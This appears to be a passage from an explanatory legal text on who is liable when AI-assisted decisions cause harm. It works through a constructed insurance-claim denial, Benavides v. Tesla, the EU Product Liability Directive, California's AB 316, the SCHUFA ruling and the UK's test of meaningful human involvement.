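When several parties are at fault, comparative fault rules let a court assign each a percentage of the fault. A further rule determines how much the patient can collect from each party. Suppose the patient's loss is $600,000 and a court assigns 60% to the insurer and 40% to the supplier. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full sum from either company, which can then claim the other's share. Under several liability, the insurer owes only $360,000 and the supplier only $240,000. If the supplier is bankrupt, the insurer bears the missing $240,000 under joint and several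 liability, while the patient bears it under several liability.

Special rules can override this. If the patient has an American health plan through an employer, the federal statute ERISA generally limits recovery to the value of the denied benefit. The insurer might then owe the price of the treatment but nothing for the illness, even if it set its quota badly.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Miami jury assigned numerical shares of fault to a driver and to the company whose system he was supervising. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring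 her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury put Angulo's damages at $70 million, as Tesla (2025) stated in its post-trial motion, and awarded Benavides Leon's parents $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's part of the total is

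0.33 × ($70 million + $59 million) = $42.57 million

The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to the widely reported $243 million. Tesla, with a third of the fault, thus faces a bill larger than the plaintiffs' total assessed losses.

Tesla does not have to pay the other 67%, or $86.43 million, because Florida has largely replaced joint and several liability with several liability. For that share, the plaintiffs have only what McGee's settlement brought them. Under such a rule, a defendant gains by blaming someone who is absent from the courtroom. If the patient in the denied claim settled early with the insurer for a small sum, the supplier would have a strong reason to tell the jury about the nurse's 9 seconds.

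#### What the jury had to decide about cause

The plaintiffs alleged three design defects: Tesla let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for, it checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel instead of with a camera, and the automatic braking did not respond to obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla had given inadequate warnings. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) reported that the judge had ruled before the trial that a reasonable jury could accept the main defect theories.

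Tesla replied that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla added in its motion that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision, and that the plaintiffs' experts only speculated that other features would have changed McGee's behaviour.

McGee's admission proves that his inattention was a cause, but it does not rule out other causes. The plaintiffs argued that a better system would have kept him attentive, or would have refused to steer on that road and so given him a reason to look up. Like the counterfactual about the nurse and the recommendation, this one is hard to prove for a single person on a single evening. Tesla's point about the accelerator is strongest against the braking theory and weaker against the theory about unsuitable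 roads, since a driver who knows that nothing is steering the car may not go looking for a phone.

The jury found McGee 67% at fault. If he had been the one suing, he would have recovered nothing in most American states, as Marquette Law School points out. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, so the Benavides verdict is a poor guide to how their families would fare in court.

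#### The missing crash data

Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "snapshot", a package of data that the company can turn into a video of what the car detected. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers and had no snapshot. In 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and their experts recovered the whole package, along with proof that Tesla had received it.

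The plaintiffs asked the judge to rule against Tesla outright, or at least to treat the defect as proved. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) refused both requests. The judge accepted that Tesla had possessed the data throughout, but found that its failure to locate the data was negligent and that there was too little evidence of intent. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before trial, in time for their experts to use it. The judge ordered Tesla to pay the fees and costs connected with recovering and testing the data.

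Recovering the crash data depended on luck and skill. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car had marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do after uploading such data. When Tesla proposed switching the computer on, the plaintiffs' hired hacker objected because that could have started an update and overwritten the file. He worked from a forensic copy instead. A Tesla engineer testified that someone had probably acted to delete the company's central copy as well, but Tesla maintains that the relevant data was never deleted or corrupted.

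Both sides then claimed that the data helped them. In the video, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. A car traveling at 62 mph covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs stressed that the car had detected the danger and had not warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver had time to react. Both arguments can be true, because a person watching the road could have seen its end well before the car's cameras identified the SUV.

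The dispute may have hurt Tesla beyond the fees. The judge eventually ruled that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. In its motion, Tesla called this argument prejudicial and asked for a new trial. The jury gave no reasons, so nobody can say how much the argument influenced it.

#### The appeal

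In February 2026, the judge upheld the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July in support of Tesla, argues that the verdict punishes the company for offering one safety feature without several others that were not yet customary. It warns that manufacturers will respond by offering fewer safety features. The concern is reasonable, but a manufacturer can also respond by limiting where its feature works, which was one of the plaintiffs' proposals.

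The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million, based on compensatory damages of $42.57 million. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page, and the court appears not to have ruled since.

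After the Uber crash in Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the driver. The difference is partly that a criminal court decides whether the accused person is guilty, while a civil jury given a list of parties can find two of them at fault for the same death.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European claimants will soon get help with evidence of this kind. The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. If the claims model in the constructed case was already in use by then, the old rules would still apply unless a later update changed it so substantially that it counted as a new product.

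*EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains that the Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The supplier of the claims model could therefore be liable even if it was not at fault, provided the model was defective, meaning it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. A court would have to decide what safety a patient can expect from software that only recommends payment or denial. The supplier could also argue that a recommendation is merely information, which the Directive does not treat as a product.

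The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A patient whose illness worsened could use it. A patient who borrowed money and paid for the treatment, or a job applicant whom a biased system rejected, would need another legal basis. EUR-Lex's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves national claims based on contract or fault in place.

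#### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But according to the European Parliament, the claimant can ask a court for access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. The claimant must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

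Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains that courts must presume a product is defective if the defendant withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

A further presumption helps patients who cannot prove their case even after the supplier hands over everything, because only a specialist with the original system could. If the technical difficulty is excessive and the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The replays in the constructed case would easily meet that standard. A patient who had only the supplier's logs might meet it by showing that the retrieval step returned five of the six documents.

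Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same when someone else's act contributed to the damage, so the supplier cannot use the nurse's conduct to reduce what it owes the patient. Two companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. The supplier can still seek a contribution from the insurer under national law, and the nurse's 9 seconds would matter in that dispute. This is nearly the opposite of Benavides, in which the driver's fault reduced Tesla's compensatory damages by two-thirds.

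#### What this does to the value of logs

A company that expects lawsuits may see a log as evidence against itself, and under the older rules it often gained from not having one, since the claimant had to prove the defect. The Directive weakens that incentive. One recital lists a product without the legally required means of logging its operation as an example of breaking safety rules. A provider that neglected the AI Act's logging duties could therefore face a presumption that its product was defective.

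The disclosure rule, however, covers only evidence that the defendant has. A supplier that lawfully deleted its log after the AI Act's six-month minimum may have nothing to withhold, and the patient would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases. But the deletion also deprives the supplier of its best means of rebuttal. Claimants generally have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The manufacturer's exposure normally lasts ten years from when the product reached the market, or up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear, so six months of logs will cover very little of that time.

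The new incentives apply mainly to records about the model. An insurer that only uses the system is not its manufacturer, so a patient who blames the quota or the nurse must rely on national negligence law and disclosure rules. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but abandoned it in 2025. An insurer can become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the software outside the supplier's control, much as it can become a provider under the AI Act.

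National law will also affect the result. A patient sues under the statute that a member state passed to carry out the Directive, and normally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company if the state misses the deadline for passing one. States may also decide whether to keep the "development risk" defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The defence would hardly help the supplier of the claims model, because a test on a six-document file could have revealed the fault.

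### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil lawsuits who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026).

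The ban is narrow, as Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* observes. It does not make anyone liable, and the plaintiff still has to prove a recognised wrong, such as failure to take ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites the existing provision that requires such care in its analysis of the bill.

In the denied claim, the insurer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model had decided on its own. It could still argue that it had no reason to expect missing letters, or that the supplier had hidden the fault. The supplier could still argue that the nurse should have opened the tab. The statute therefore stops companies from blaming the model, which cannot pay damages, but not from blaming the employee involved. A court will need the records of the quota and the screen to judge whether the nurse should have opened the tab.

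### When the law treats a reviewed decision as automated

Under European data protection law, it also matters whether the reviewer made a decision at all. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations need a specific justification for such decisions, such as explicit consent, and must usually let the person affected obtain human intervention and contest the result. Many organisations have assumed that an employee's signature takes a decision outside this article.

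The EU Court of Justice weakened that assumption in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had processed her data. It declined to disclose the details of its method and argued that it only supplied information, while its customers made the decisions.

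The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The judges also found that ruling otherwise would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would have no duty to explain a decision it had not made, and the bank could not explain a score without knowing how the agency had calculated it. The insurer and its supplier are in much the same position over the missing letter.

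An investigator can help show whether a department draws strongly on a recommendation. In the constructed department, the nurses' failure to catch 69% of seeded wrong denials would be better evidence that the department does so than their low override rate. SCHUFA concerned a score passed from one company to another, so a court might reason differently about a model that an insurer runs itself. It could instead ask whether the nurse's approval was genuine enough to make the insurer's decision a human one.

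The Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked that question in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's part in the decisions was little more than symbolic, noting that Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. It held the lack of records against the company. The pending American suits against Cigna and UnitedHealth raise a similar question about doctors' reviews, though under insurance contracts and state law.

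#### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act's provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, where profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

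The Act also loosened the rules by letting organisations make most solely automated decisions without one of the old justifications, provided that they inform people, let them make representations and contest the result, and offer human intervention. The stricter rules still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, including health data. In a British version of the denied claim, whether the insurer could lawfully decide this way would therefore still depend on whether the nurse's approval was meaningful. If it was not, the insurer would generally need the patient's explicit consent, or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest.

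The statute sets no minimum review time. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has long advised in its guidance that reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider all the available information and have the authority and competence to depart from it. The nurse had formal authority and a licence but considered none of the documents, so the approval would probably fail.

Because the test applies to each decision, two claims from the same shift could have different legal status. Suppose the nurse's log shows 109 files read in full and 291 approved in 9 seconds each. The first group would probably count as human decisions and most of the second as automated, although the same nurse signed all 400. An insurer that kept only the signatures could not tell patients which kind of decision they had received.
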